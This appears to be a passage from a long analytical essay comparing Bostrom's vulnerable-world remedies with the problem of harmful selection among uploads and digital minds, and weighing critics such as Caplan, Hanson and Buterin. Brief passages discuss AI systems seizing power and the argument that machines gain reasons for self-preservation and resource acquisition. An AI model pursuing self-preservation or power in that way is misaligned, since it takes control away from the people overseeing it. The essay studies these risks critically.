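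Fragility is another danger that is easy to confuse with selection. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* discusses the possibility that a certain kind of complexity makes civilization liable to catastrophic or even existential failure. It observes that risks from a complex interplay of failures receive less attention than risks with one specific source, because they are harder to understand. Selection probably receives less attention for the same reason. But a fragile world needs spare capacity and independent backups, which would not help an upload whose rivals work harder.

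Some writers would not call gradual harm an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the term for a single decisive event and excludes events that are bad only in combination. By that definition, selection would qualify only if there were a moment after which nobody could reverse it. Such a moment might well come, for example when the competitors became strong enough to overrule everyone else, but the people living through it might not recognize it.

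### The problems compared

The table compares harmful selection with a Type-1 vulnerability, the kind that creates the need for universal surveillance.

| | Easy destruction (Type-1) | Harmful selection |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the remedy must restrain | A few would-be destroyers | Productive agents who now break no law |
| Agreement that the act is wrong | More than 99 per cent | Disputed |
| Speed | Minutes to months for each attack | Centuries at a small growth gap, much less for uploads |
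| Warning | Perhaps days before the first attack | A long trend with no obvious alarm |
| Tolerance of failures | Almost none for the worst weapons | High, if someone corrects them |
| Duration | Until there is an affordable protection | As long as faster-growing rivals can arise |
| Reach | Every place from which an attack could reach large populations | Every place where rivals could gather resources |

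The second row matters most for politics. Bostrom says that, within a country, the vulnerability argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of. He adds that the supermajority should also hold when people are weighted by their power. Blowing up a city easily meets this standard, but renting a language module does not, since the people who do it and their customers presumably approve of it.

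Weighting by power creates a further problem, because selection changes who has the power. Suppose that agents who want to restrain outsourcing hold 99.9 per cent of all resources, and that everyone else's resources grow one percentage point a year faster. After about 230 years, the first group's share falls to 99 per cent, so the policy no longer has more than 99 per cent support by that measure, even if nobody has changed their mind. Selection does not usually weaken the consensus against mass murder in this way, because murderers do not usually gain wealth faster than other people.

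The two problems also differ in the warning they are likely to give. The two most ambitious attempts at a limited world government so far, the League of Nations and the United Nations, both grew out of world wars, as Bostrom notes. Selection is unlikely to produce a comparable shock. If a singleton that could control selection ever formed, the immediate reason might well be some other disaster, and its founders would then have designed it for another purpose.

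Hendrycks draws a similar contrast. He argues that the task is to keep humans from becoming a second-class species in a world of many competing AI systems, and he criticizes the view that it is to stop one system from getting loose and suddenly wiping everyone out. He thinks some misalignment (AI systems with goals that differ from what people want) is inevitable, because evolutionary forces never stop acting on humans or machines. If he is right, any remedy has to include regular correction, because the problem can't be solved once and for all.

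### How many failures each policy can survive

Missing a single release of a sufficiently deadly pathogen could be fatal at once. By contrast, a group of agents that escapes the tax on outsourcing while owning a millionth of what everyone else owns would need about 1,400 years to catch up if its resources grew one percentage point a year faster. The authorities could overlook it for several centuries and still have time to respond.

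We can estimate how much enforcement would be enough. Relative to everyone else's, the group's resources multiply by e, or about 2.72, each century. An audit held once a century would therefore keep the group from gaining if it recovered at least

1 − 1/e

of those resources, or about 63 per cent. A yearly audit would need to recover only 1 per cent. The surveillance system that faced 8,000 lone attackers could miss only about one in 800,000. A tax office could let a third of the hidden wealth escape at each of its centennial audits and still succeed.

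This tolerance has two limits, and the first is the size of the growth gap. If one upload in a million copied itself without restraint, doubling every ten days, and the others did not copy themselves, the copies would outnumber everyone else after about 200 days. Their wealth would grow much more slowly than their numbers, but a government that expected to have centuries to respond would still be badly unprepared.

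The other limit is that someone must eventually catch the evaders. A group that leaves the solar system at great speed may never face another audit, and its small advantage can then accumulate for as long as it finds new resources. Such an escape defeats the policy even if the group is small when it leaves.

Bostrom proposes that a singleton could enforce its laws over such distances by giving every colonizer a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws. One of these laws would require any offspring to have the same desire. Verification would improve with technology, so that the probability of defection approached zero. The singleton could also postpone wide colonization until it knew how to do this.

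If the number of colonies doubles each generation, the failure rate per colony must fall by more than half each generation, or the expected total of defecting colonies will keep growing. A mistake made at launch may be impossible to correct, so at that point the selection problem resembles the pathogen problem.

### The powers each remedy needs

The two remedies overlap less than their common association with central power suggests.

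| Power | Against easy destruction | Against harmful selection |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | What people do and handle, in real time | What agents own, how fast they grow and how their minds are organized |
| Interception | Essential, often within minutes | Rarely needed |
| Taxation | Only to pay for the system | Essential and permanent |
| Control over the creation of new agents | Not essential | Needed for the most dangerous types |
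| Power over states | To make each one police its people and keep the peace | To stop any of them from growing by abandoning the policy |
| Absence of outside rivals | Not needed if rivals cooperate on this matter | Needed for as long as the policy lasts |

Both remedies involve monitoring, but of different things. A freedom officer who sees someone join two pieces of metal cannot tell from this whether that person's assets are growing faster than the average. A yearly audit of accounts could show that, but it would not catch someone who builds a bomb in a minute.

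Power over states is the strongest common element. If a nuclear first strike were safe for the attacker, Bostrom suggests that an effective global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then inspect the states as intrusively as necessary. It might also keep some nuclear weapons in case anyone tried to rebuild an arsenal. An institution with that much military strength could probably enforce a common tax policy too, but the vulnerability argument would give it no reason to, because it would need to make states cooperate only on matters that threaten devastation.

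Bostrom argues that to suppress evolutionary selection, a singleton would also have to prevent internal challenges to its constitution from arising, because otherwise it might evolve into something that dropped the policy. A surveillance system might be temporary, ending when a cheap vaccine or some other protection became available, but a policy against selection can safely end only when faster-growing rivals can no longer arise or no longer matter.

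### What a singleton can do by definition

In his 2006 note, Bostrom lists problems that a singleton could solve. Besides arms races and harmful evolution, they include a wasteful race to colonize space and the extreme inequality that might follow if one group gained a decisive technological lead.

The claim that a singleton could solve all of these problems is nearly true by definition. Bostrom treats the ability to solve global coordination problems as the property all singletons share, so if arms races and harmful selection are coordination problems, a singleton can solve them.

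This argument identifies a common cause of the two problems: several independent powers stand at the top of the world order, and each would lose out by holding back while the others go ahead. But it does not show that anyone could build a singleton, that a singleton would use its abilities to solve these problems, or that weaker remedies would fail. Bostrom says only that such problems "may be unsolvable" in a world of many independent agencies, and that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral".

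The list also leaves out the lone bomb-maker. An arms race is a contest between powers, so it belongs with Type-2a vulnerabilities. A person who destroys one city doesn't threaten the existence or supremacy of a world government, just as an ordinary murderer doesn't threaten the state. A singleton could therefore be supreme and still lack the means to stop the apocalyptic residual. It would have the authority to build those means, but it might never do so, or might do so badly. Reliable preventive policing doesn't require a singleton either, since a group of sovereign states could police their people almost perfectly and remain rivals in everything else.

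### Five candidate institutions

National surveillance under a treaty would be enough for Type-1 vulnerabilities if every state signed and every state's system worked. It would not prevent a safe first strike, and one persistent holdout could undo it.

To suppress selection, the states would have to agree on a common tax. A country that cheated would gain only gradually, so the others could impose sanctions long before it became dominant. The agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a partial precedent, but *The lethal reality hypothesis*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, notes that the ozone solution was not very expensive. Giving up growth for ever would cost much more. A competing minority with 1 per cent of all resources and an advantage of one percentage point in annual growth would draw level in 460 years. An agreement with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in any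 year has only about a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long.

Bostrom thinks one dominant superpower that acts only in emergencies could in theory be enough for the vulnerability argument, though he adds that a state able to impose its will on all others would already be a weak or latent form of global governance. But this arrangement conflicts with his own point about timing. If there are only days of warning, the superpower cannot wait for the emergency before making other countries build surveillance systems. It would have to intervene in peacetime and then leave the systems on standby.

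Such a power would be almost useless against selection. No year in a slow trend is clearly an emergency, so a state that acted only in emergencies might never act. It would also have to protect its own lead. Suppose it has ten times the combined resources of its rivals, but supporting eudaemonic life keeps its annual growth rate half a percentage point below theirs. They will catch up in about 460 years. Before then it must either abandon the policy or restrict its rivals' growth, and if it can restrict their growth indefinitely, it has become a singleton.

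**A democratic world state** could hold every power in the table, but selection can change the electorate it answers to. If each copy of an upload can vote, a tiny minority that copies itself freely could win an election within a year. The state could prevent this by limiting copying, or by making all the copies of a person share one vote. Sharing votes would leave billions of separate minds with almost no say, which is hard to call democratic, so the state would need to control the creation of new agents from the start.

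Even without copying, voters might gradually come to prefer growth. A constitution could prevent ordinary majorities from removing protections for eudaemonic life, but this would also entrench the founders' judgement about which lives are worth living, including any mistakes. A constitutional ban on mass murder does not raise the same problem, because later generations are very unlikely to want a right to commit it.

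**A minimal machine enforcer.** Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice in daily life. It would enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave everything else alone. This suits the vulnerability argument well because most people would never trigger an intervention, although the machine would still have to watch everyone to detect those who did.

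The same surveillance system might help with the problem of evolutionary selection by preventing theft, so that patient agents could keep what they had saved. But to deal with unclaimed resources and changing values, it would also have to allocate new territory, collect taxes and sometimes forbid new kinds of minds.

"Minimal" can also describe how much power an authority uses rather than how much it has. In the evolution paper, Bostrom says that a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" that allowed novelty and experiments, because it could still step in later if something went wrong. To keep that ability, it would need overwhelming strength even if it rarely interfered, because it would have to meet every future challenge from agents who may by then be very capable.

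In Bostrom's version of a shared moral code, people who follow the code treat each other better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and enforcement is feasible, joining is in each person's self-interest, and the code may spread to everyone.

This fails against the apocalyptic residual, because self-interest does not restrain its members. If all but one person in a million followed the code, 8,000 people would not. The followers could watch their neighbours and intervene, but doing so reliably would require something like the Panopticon, staffed by volunteers.

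The code looks much more promising against selection. If followers refuse to trade with agents who give up everything for growth, those agents lose the benefits of a large market. The refusal works as a tax as long as the loss exceeds their growth advantage. But this depends on the followers having most of the resources. If outsiders became the larger group, they could trade among themselves, and a boycott would hurt the followers more. Outsiders would also try to pass as followers, as they would with subsidies.

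The least demanding institutions therefore tend to solve only one of the two problems. A superpower that acts only in emergencies might stop a bomb-maker but would do nothing about evolutionary selection, while a moral code could restrain competition without stopping the bomb-maker. A democratic world state or a machine enforcer could solve both problems, but only with a combination of powers that neither problem requires by itself.

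### How one remedy can worsen the other problem

Surveillance without strong global governance may make states more dangerous to each other, as Bostrom warned, and it may also intensify selection among them. A government that can see what everyone does could collect more tax, detect idleness and direct more of the national income into growth. Rival governments would then be under pressure to do the same, and countries that left their people more leisure would fall behind. The vulnerability argument calls for global governance as well as surveillance, but countries can build surveillance without global governance, and Bostrom observes a faster and more robust trend towards surveillance.

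He also admits that the two parts of his remedy could interfere with each other. In theory, achieving either good global coordination or effective national policing might make the other less likely. Leaders with powerful surveillance might also be more prone to foolish decisions, which would increase the risk of a Type-0 accident. Kasirzadeh describes another risk, in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance until democratic institutions weaken. Surveillance meant to prevent a sudden catastrophe would then contribute to an accumulative one.

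Solving the vulnerability problem could bring the selection problem closer. Bostrom expects that surveillance and global governance together would make it safe to continue scientific and technological development even if the world is vulnerable. That development might lead to mind uploading and advanced AI, which a well-protected world would have less reason to delay than one that feared every invention. The authority might delay uploading until it had a policy for digital minds, but its mandate to prevent mass destruction would not obviously extend to that.

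Uncontrolled copying of minds would also make preventive policing harder. If the population grew from eight billion to eight trillion minds, and one in a million still wanted to destroy civilization, there would be eight million potential attackers. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, the system could miss only about one attempt in 800 million. Controlling the creation of new agents would therefore help with both problems.

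How selection would affect the motives of potential attackers is less clear. Agents who die in their own attacks leave no further copies, so competition might gradually make such agents rarer. However, an upload could send one copy to its death and survive through the others, so it would lose much less by attacking. The selection remedy is also meant to protect a wide variety of minds, and doing so would preserve some of the variety that produces the apocalyptic residual.

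Bostrom noted in the evolution paper that better surveillance might help a singleton to form, which could make selection easier to control. In the 2006 note, he added that wider use of cryptography might make it harder for strongly centralized singletons to form. This complicates the case for structured transparency, which relies on cryptography. The tools that might let an auditor check a mind without learning its secrets might also let the mind hide what the auditor needs to see.

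Creating the authority could itself start the kind of war that the vulnerability argument is meant to prevent. Bostrom warns that it would be especially risky for one nation to try to form a singleton by force while others still had significant power, and that trying to prevent a singleton could sometimes be dangerous too. A state that expected permanent subordination to a rival would have a strong reason to attack first, as in a Type-2a vulnerability. If evolutionary selection is slow, there is time to seek an agreement and avoid such a war. The vulnerability argument allows less delay, because the protection might have to be in place before anyone knows which weapon it must stop.

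## Critics who fear the authority more than the danger

Even if states could create a central authority without a war, some critics think it would be more dangerous than anything it prevented. They give several independent reasons: its rulers may abuse their powers, it would have no rivals to correct it, and its failure could be permanent. Some add that the catastrophe it guards against is too unlikely to justify it.

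### What Bostrom concedes

Bostrom accepts much of this. He says better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion. A ruling ideology or an intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs or unusual habits could no longer stay anonymous. Encryption would not help them, since their freedom tags would film whatever they typed. Even without persecution, people who knew that everything they said was recorded might become guarded and conventional, for fear of an angry mob or permanent damage to their reputations.

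Global governance could reduce useful competition and variety among states and leave the world with a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured a world government, political progress could end, because the regime might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way to live. A world government would also be more remote from its people than any national one, so they might regard it as less legitimate, and it might drift from their interests.

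Bostrom weighs these drawbacks against some benefits unrelated to mass destruction. Effective policing could reduce the need for harsh punishments and help strangers trust each other. Global governance could prevent ordinary wars, cut military spending and increase transfers to the world's poor.

Bostrom says little more about the dangers of stronger governance because he considers them well known. Hanson disagrees in his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He thinks that if Bostrom looks for unappreciated benefits of governance, someone should look for unappreciated costs too. Hanson does not oppose stronger institutions as such. He suggests giving priority to finding better ways of governing, so that people can have more of the benefits without the costs.

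A surveillance system remains dangerous even when it is switched off. Bostrom quotes a 2013 article by Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might follow that rule strictly for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government that panicked or meant harm could use them against everyone.

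### A calm project or a crisis project

Bostrom's reply is that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse one begun in a crisis, and some simple algebra shows what this requires. Let p be the chance that a crisis comes and leads a government to build the system, and c the chance that a system built in a crisis ends in tyranny. If nobody builds anything in advance, the risk is pc. If the careful project goes ahead, the system exists whether or not the crisis comes. Let k be the chance of tyranny without a crisis and k′ the chance with one. The risk is then

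(1 − p)k + pk′

Suppose c is 40 per cent, and good safeguards keep both k and k′ at 10 per cent. The careful project then reduces the risk as long as p is above 25 per cent. But if a government would override the safeguards in a crisis, k′ is also 40 per cent, and the project can only increase the risk, however likely the crisis is. The percentages are invented, but they show that even careful founders would need safeguards that survive an emergency, when a government has most reason to remove them.

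Haste does seem to make decisions worse. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the Cuban missile crisis and believed that the Americans would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse then imagine twentieth-century history running ten times as fast, so that the crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. They think AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human decisions and institutions speed up much less.

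This supports Bostrom's view that a system designed in a crisis would be worse than one designed at leisure. It also reduces the chance that anyone would have time to defend the older safeguards. Bostrom's fallback position is that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection against Type-1 threats.

His reply gives the selection argument much less support. A slow trend may never produce a crisis, and if there is no hurried project to pre-empt, a careful one only adds its own risk of tyranny.

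### Would the rulers use their power well?

Bostrom writes that under effective global governance, the solution to a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first "becomes trivial", since the authority can forbid every state to use it. Critics answer that governments often have the power to solve a problem but choose to make it worse. Many subsidize farming and fossil fuels in ways that economists consider wasteful, because the people who benefit are few and well organized, while everyone else pays a little and hardly notices. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions more people. Bostrom could reply that he was describing what an effective authority would be able to do, but the critics' objection is that it might not choose to do it.

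Even an authority that sincerely wanted to prevent mass destruction would have reasons to do more than that. It could not prevent destruction if it lost power, so it would be tempted to treat its opponents as part of the threat. It might prefer a stagnant economy, because growth creates new groups who want influence, such as the merchants and industrialists in Europe. It might even develop black-ball weapons itself to stay ahead of possible rebels. This reasoning resembles a familiar argument about AI systems, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

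Governments do not always give in to these temptations. Most established democracies have armies that could overthrow the elected government but do not. However, their generals cannot watch every opposition politician all day.

A totalitarian world government could do enormous harm. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century. That is about a twelfth of the 1.2 billion deaths that would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation today, 15 per cent of the world's population, but none of those regimes ruled the whole world. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, argues that totalitarianism probably would not cause extinction, since 75 per cent of Cambodia's population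 was still alive after three years of Khmer Rouge rule. But a world government created to prevent devastation would itself cause it if it killed a quarter of humanity, which is well above Bostrom's threshold.

Ćirković worries about totalitarianism too, but he defends Bostrom on this point, arguing that Bostrom's measures raise the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat, and that an unlucky world might need something like the Panopticon. This is reasonable if governments know the size of the threat before they act, but if they build the system against a weapon that nobody has invented, they cannot know whether it is proportionate.

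Other defenders point out that Bostrom's claim is conditional and that he recommends global governance as well as surveillance. Some critics do write as if he had simply proposed the Panopticon. If the alternative really is devastation, critics who show that rulers would abuse their powers must also show that the abuse would be worse than the devastation, or that the system would not prevent the devastation.

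The objection applies even more strongly to the selection argument, because an authority that changes the terms of competition has to judge which ways of living deserve support and which kinds of mind nobody may create. *Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, criticizes the dominant approach to existential risk as unrepresentative and undemocratic. Cremer and Kemp also object that defining such risks by the loss of value ties the field to a particular group's values. The vulnerability argument mostly avoids this problem because Bostrom measures devastation by deaths and economic output, but the selection argument requires someone to decide which agents count as eudaemonic.

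Caplan discusses a similar power in genetic engineering. He argues that parents who could choose their children's genes would want different things, so the world would remain diverse but become healthier and cleverer. A government that began by screening out violent temperaments would be tempted to select for conformity too, and might end up with a population docile enough to make totalitarianism stable.

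The table shows his estimates of the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knows now | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate screening for personality; parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening; extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
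| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Someone who accepts the selection argument could question Caplan's optimism about parents. If parents all wanted their children to succeed in the same competitive economy, their choices might converge without any government direction, roughly as the minds in "all work and no fun" lose their pastimes. The freedom that Caplan relies on to prevent tyranny might therefore let harmful selection continue. His warning about regulation still holds, so leaving parents free and regulating their choices both have serious drawbacks.

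### The loss of rivals

Caplan's lowest and highest estimates both depend on how many countries there are. Like Bostrom, he values rival governments because people can leave a bad one and learn from a better one, and he adds that capital can leave too. He thinks economic integration doesn't require political union, since any country can adopt free trade on its own.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also emphasizes the freedom to leave. It adds that voters already know too little about their national governments and would be an even weaker check on a world government.

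In his note on singletons, Bostrom acknowledges that some would be inefficient because they would add layers of bureaucracy. But he warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and inclined to micromanage. A superintelligent machine might have none of these faults. He answers the complaint about efficiency, but not the fear that a singleton would have bad aims. If it did, being efficient would make it more harmful, because no rivals would exist to limit the damage.

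By Caplan's estimates, lasting totalitarianism is 250 times as likely if the number of countries falls to one as it is if the number holds steady. But his estimates do not fit together well. If the risk is 25 per cent with one country and 5 per cent overall, the chance of ending up with one country can be at most 20 per cent. Yet Caplan also writes that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than an even chance, his overall estimate should be above 12.5 per cent, unless he meant a loose world government that left many countries independent.

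The 25 per cent figure also may not isolate the effect of unification. The world could become one country because a totalitarian state conquered the rest. A union that countries joined by agreement might be much safer.

On these estimates, going from a stable number of countries to a single world government adds 24.9 percentage points to the risk of a thousand years of totalitarianism. If that outcome were as bad as the devastation of civilization, a world government would have to reduce the chance of devastation by about 25 points to be worth having. If it were more than about four times as bad, no world government could be worth having for this reason alone, since a probability cannot fall by more than 100 points.

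The mildest disaster Bostrom counts as devastation, a severe slump lasting just over a decade, seems unlikely to be even a quarter as bad as a thousand years of totalitarian rule. The calculation changes if the danger is extinction, though Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He does not want anyone to rely heavily on his figures, and wrote in a 2008 post on the economics website Econlib that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously.

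The loss of rivals is a more complicated problem for the selection argument, because the authority is supposed to restrain rivalry. Competition for people and capital rewards a government for pleasing those it most needs to keep. In an economy of uploads, these might be the agents who reinvest everything. If a country taxed them to support eudaemonic life, they could send copies of themselves across the border, and the government would have to cut the tax or let its economy shrink. The freedom to leave would protect people from a tyrant, but it would also undermine the policy meant to protect them from selection.

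Comparing policies has a similar weakness. When countries try different policies, observers can see which country grows fastest, but growth is a misleading measure if the worry is that it comes at the expense of everything else. Observers would also need to know how good life was in each country, which for digital minds might mean knowing whether they were conscious.

A singleton could preserve some of these benefits by letting its regions govern themselves and its people move between them. But if the regions competed freely for residents and investment, selection would begin again inside the singleton. The centre could prevent this by taxing the fast-growing regions and supporting the others. Badly run regions would then suffer less for their mistakes, and nobody outside the singleton could discipline the centre when it governed badly.

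### Could a tyranny last for ever?

Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping allowed the Chinese to return to relatively normal lives. *Stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the typical reasons such regimes fall.

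A world government with advanced technology might escape foreign defeat, conspiracy and succession crises. It would face no foreign army, and constant surveillance could expose a conspiracy while it was still small. Succession would be harder to control, but a machine that ruled, or that enforced a dead founder's instructions, would not grow old. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable for ever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges from emerging.

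To last 1,000 years, a world government would probably have to remove nearly every cause of collapse. If war, resistance and failed succession each had a 1 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year, half of such regimes would be gone after about 23 years. A world government that eliminated war and resistance but not failed succession would still have only an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the combined risk from all causes would have to be below 0.07 per cent a year.

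AI makes such stability more plausible because it could reduce rulers' dependence on other people. Until now, every dictator has needed soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order or leak a secret. Even Bostrom's Panopticon has large numbers of freedom officers. If AI systems did these jobs, a small group could hold power with little cooperation from anyone else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list "AI-enabled autocracies" as one of the main challenges of a period of very rapid AI progress. They distinguish the risk of AI systems seizing power from the risk of people seizing power through their control of superintelligent AI. They estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. If this continued, a group with a modest lead in AI might gain a decisive advantage before other institutions could react.

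They recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. This would make it harder for one group to take over. But they also list new weapons of mass destruction among the challenges, and wider access to advanced AI might help more people make them. A policy that reduces the risk of tyranny could therefore increase the risk from the apocalyptic residual.

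MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that some agreements to share power can be made only before the rapid progress begins. Like Bostrom, they want to prepare in advance, but they would use that time to prevent extreme concentrations of power.

A tyrant who replaced disloyal officers with AI to stay in power might lose power to the machines if their developers could not reliably control their goals. This would do little to help everyone else, because the machines might be just as hard to remove.

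Permanence is mainly a drawback for surveillance, which a cheap defence might make unnecessary, but a policy against evolutionary selection requires it. Any technique that could preserve a good constitution would work equally well for a bad one. If the rulers of 1800 could have made their idea of a good society permanent, many would have included slavery. The founders of a singleton could make a mistake just as obvious to later generations, who would be unable to correct it.

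### Is the danger too unlikely?

Caplan fears that exaggerated predictions of doom could be used to justify a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. In his Econlib post, he quotes his chapter's advice that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He argues that few of the problems that totalitarian movements called intolerable really were. Countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while those that waged "total war" on it often choked off growth and starved their people.

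In a later Econlib (2016) post, he argues that true disasters must be extremely rare. If most fears had come true, humanity would be extinct or back in the Stone Age, and humanity is very unlikely to have been lucky a million times in a row. He also recommends asking how often people have predicted doom from the same source, because many false predictions suggest that people are prone to paranoia about it.

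A good safety record tells us more about the next invention than about all future inventions together. Suppose that n inventions have been safe so far, and that we began with no idea how risky an invention is, treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the next m inventions are all safe is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Caplan's million safe inventions are compatible with a serious risk over the long run. After that many, the chance that the next one is disastrous is only about one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster in the next million is about one in two. These figures rest on a crude starting assumption, and someone with good reason to think inventions are very safe would get lower ones.

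Caplan's argument from the historical record is stronger against Bostrom's ordinary hypothesis than against x-VWH, the version about existential catastrophe, because people would remember an invention that had killed 15 per cent of humanity, but nobody would have survived to record one that killed everyone.

Hanson adds in his post that existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and he suggests studying the policy response to fears about nanotechnology. If he is right, a government that took the danger seriously might still respond harmfully. But no totalitarian government has ever ruled the world, let alone for a thousand years, so anyone who dismisses black balls for lack of a precedent should also doubt Caplan's 25 per cent.

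Unlike the objections about abuse and permanence, this one does not apply to the selection argument. In that argument, Bostrom fears that ordinary competition will continue under new conditions, which requires no rare event. Counting past disasters cannot show whether humour or consciousness will still be an advantage when minds can be copied. Caplan wants to give centuries of success heavy weight, which is close to the "Panglossian" confidence that Bostrom wrote the evolution paper to challenge.

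Caplan's advice about moderation may suit the threat of slow evolutionary selection better than the threat of technologies that make destruction easy. If some groups grow only slightly faster than others, people could wait a century and use the time to learn more about consciousness and how to restrain governments. The advice would be much more dangerous if uploads could copy themselves quickly.

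## Critics who would rely on defence and dispersed power

Critics who distrust a world authority still have to explain how the world could survive a black ball without one. Some propose defences that would make attacks fail. If a virus can't spread, it matters much less who releases it, and nobody has to watch eight billion people to identify the attacker in advance.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme of this kind in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants inventors to work fastest on technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help people attack, and to avoid those that give more power to a central authority. He cites the freedom tag as an example of the control he wants to avoid.

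One of his reasons is that a central authority may itself cause the harm. He notes that government-funded research may have started the Covid pandemic, a claim that remains disputed, and that the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He also thinks that free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, he expects either a constant danger of catastrophe or a "protector" who takes charge permanently. He thereby concedes a good deal to Bostrom, because his view implies that dispersed power may not last unless someone makes defence effective.

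### Getting the defence first

Bostrom has recommended part of this programme since 2002. His principle of differential technological development is that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up protective ones. The principle applies even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, because it is still better to have a vaccine before the weapon it protects against.

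Suppose that a new weapon brings a 1 per cent chance of devastation each month until a defence is ready. If the defence takes two years, the total risk is about 21 per cent, and if it takes one year, the risk is about 11 per cent. Having the defence even one month sooner lowers the risk by almost a percentage point. Bostrom makes a similar point to scientists who say that someone else will make a dangerous discovery anyway. Their work presumably brings the discovery forward a little, since otherwise it would be wasted. But if no defence ever arrives, the risk reaches 99 per cent in about forty years, so he does not think the principle is enough.

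Buterin is keener on speeding up than on slowing down. He thinks delay does enormous harm, and that outside a totalitarian world, whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. He accepts some exceptions, such as the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2023 he asked people on three online platforms what to do with a technology too dangerous to release freely. They overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, whichever monopolist he suggested. People who answer his polls probably share his distrust of central power, so the result is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks.

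### Stopping a pathogen without watching anyone

In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. Monitoring of sewage and social media stopped the last two threats early, but this one gets further. Most people rely on the filters and ventilation that buildings already have. They also carry air testers that can detect the virus after a software update. Medical facilities everywhere will be able to make a vaccine from published instructions within weeks. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when the tester finds the virus and stay at home if they are infected. Two months later the outbreak is over.

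The story is fiction, but we can check whether its numbers are reasonable. Let R₀ be the number of people each case infects on average without any protection, and a the share of transmission that filters prevent. Suppose that 60 per cent of people follow the rules perfectly and infect nobody. The average number of people each case infects is then

R = R₀ × (1 − a) × 0.4

and the outbreak dies out if R is below 1.

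| Transmission that filters prevent | Highest R₀ the measures can contain |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 25 |

One person with measles, among the most contagious diseases known, is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Very good filtering could therefore contain almost anything that spreads through indoor air, even if 40 per cent of people ignored the rules. Surveillance meant to stop lone attackers, by contrast, would have to work almost every time.

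The number of attackers also matters much less. If R is 0.8, each initial infection leads to five infections in total (1 / (1 − 0.8)). If 8,000 attackers each infected 1,000 people, about 40 million people would catch the disease. Even if they all died, the deaths would be about 3 per cent of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

Each measure makes the others more useful. If cases double every three days, they will grow about 16,000-fold in the six weeks before a vaccine arrives. If filters and masks lengthen the doubling time to twelve days, cases will grow only about 11-fold.

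Defence also has a political advantage over surveillance, which leaves every country at risk if one refuses to watch its citizens. A country that doesn't filter its air mainly endangers itself. Travellers from there would keep carrying disease abroad, but each new outbreak in a protected country would die out.

The main weakness is that the attacker chooses the pathogen. One that spreads through water or insects would bypass air filters, one that spreads for months before causing symptoms might escape early detection, and a crop disease would not infect people at all.

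### Controls that need an authority

People can buy filters and masks without anyone's permission, and a city can test its sewage without learning what any individual is doing. Bostrom supports such protective work, but several of his other targeted measures restrict what people may do. He would have a few closely monitored companies supply DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. Suppliers would check their customers' identities, and certain laboratories would check their staff's backgrounds. He would also discourage amateur genetic engineering, for instance through licences, because he doubts that benefits such as glow-in-the-dark house plants justify the risk.

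Checking DNA orders is far less intrusive than universal surveillance, and Barnett and Scher think it could reduce some biological risks with little downside. The checks would add an obstacle that the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial did not face, because the organizers gave them their materials.

Bostrom identifies two shortcomings in existing controls on access to dangerous biology. Countries do not coordinate their rules, so attackers can look for the most lenient country. The rules also focus on samples of dangerous organisms, although information and technology are increasingly the greater concern. Software that checks orders against a list of known pathogens might also miss an AI-designed genome.

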